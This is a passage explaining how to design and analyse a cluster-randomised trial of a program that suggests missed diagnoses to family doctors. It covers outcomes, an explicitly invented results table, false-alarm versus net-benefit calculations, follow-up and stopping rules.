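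Suppose a group of family practices wants to test a program that reads a patient's notes and lists up to five conditions the doctor may not have considered. They decide to use it only for adults who return within three months with the same unexplained symptom, because serious disease is more common among these patients than among those on a first visit.

Before the trial, the program runs silently for three months. Reviewers check a random sample of patients, including some for whom it suggested no serious condition. The researchers then settle on the model version and the cut-off for showing a suggestion. They also publish the main outcomes, the thresholds and a list of conditions for which delay does harm. The list leaves out conditions that often need no treatment, such as low-grade prostate cancer.

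**Comparison group.** The researchers randomly assign 200 practices to work with or without the program, and each practice enrols 300 consecutive eligible patients. Assigning whole practices stops doctors in the comparison group from learning from the program, as some may have done in Kenya. These doctors keep their usual resources, including any AI, and the researchers record which ones they use. Doctors who have the program enter their own list of diagnoses before they see the program's.

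The main measure of benefit is the number of patients with a diagnosis from the published list confirmed within 90 days. The main measure of harm is the number who are tested for a condition they turn out not to have. Reviewers who don't know which group a patient was in decide both outcomes. They count each patient once, under the most invasive test. The results in the table are invented.

| Patients | With program (30,000) | Without (30,000) | Difference |
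|---|---|---|---|
| Listed condition confirmed within 90 days | 450 | 360 | 90 |
| Fruitless blood test only | 5,200 | 4,500 | 700 |
| Fruitless scan | 1,370 | 1,200 | 170 |
| Fruitless biopsy or endoscopy | 330 | 300 | 30 |

A difference of 90 early diagnoses is about the smallest that a trial of this size could reliably detect, assuming patients in the same practice are only slightly more alike than patients in different practices.

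**False alarms per correct new diagnosis.** The program led to 900 extra fruitless investigations and 90 extra early diagnoses, or ten false alarms per early diagnosis. With a single threshold of 10%, the net benefit would be 90 − 900 ÷ 9, or −10 diagnoses, so the program would appear to do more harm than good. But most of the extra investigations were blood tests. If doctors and patients had agreed on thresholds of 1% for a blood test, 5% for a scan and 10% for a biopsy or endoscopy, the false alarms would offset only about 19 diagnoses, leaving a net benefit of 71. The researchers should report both the ratio and the net benefit, with their margins of error.

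Ninety days of follow-up is long enough to see whether a diagnosis comes sooner, but not to see all of its consequences. The researchers also check records after 12 months for complications, further tests and wrong diagnoses still on file. They ask a sample of patients about worry after two weeks and three months. Some rare diseases take years to diagnose, so the researchers check disease registries for five years.

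Longer follow-up also helps to detect overdiagnosis. If the program only brings diagnoses forward, the comparison group should gradually catch up in number of diagnoses. If it never does, doctors in that group may still be missing disease, or the program may be finding disease that would never have caused trouble. Comparing deaths and severe complications in the two groups over the following years would help to distinguish these explanations.

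An independent committee reviews the results when a third of the patients have completed 90 days, and again when two-thirds have. It stops the trial if deaths or emergency admissions are clearly more common with the program. The statistical test for this is stricter than in the final analysis, because repeated checks raise the risk of a chance finding. The committee also stops the trial if the whole margin of error for net benefit, at the agreed thresholds, is below zero. The ratio of false alarms to new diagnoses would be a poor stopping rule because it is very unstable when there are few new diagnoses.

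The committee doesn't stop the trial early for benefit, because earlier diagnoses will appear before most of the harm from extra procedures. It pauses the trial if reviewers attribute a death or serious injury to the program's advice. The committee also pauses the trial if the developer changes the model, and the researchers then repeat the silent test before any doctor sees the new version's suggestions.
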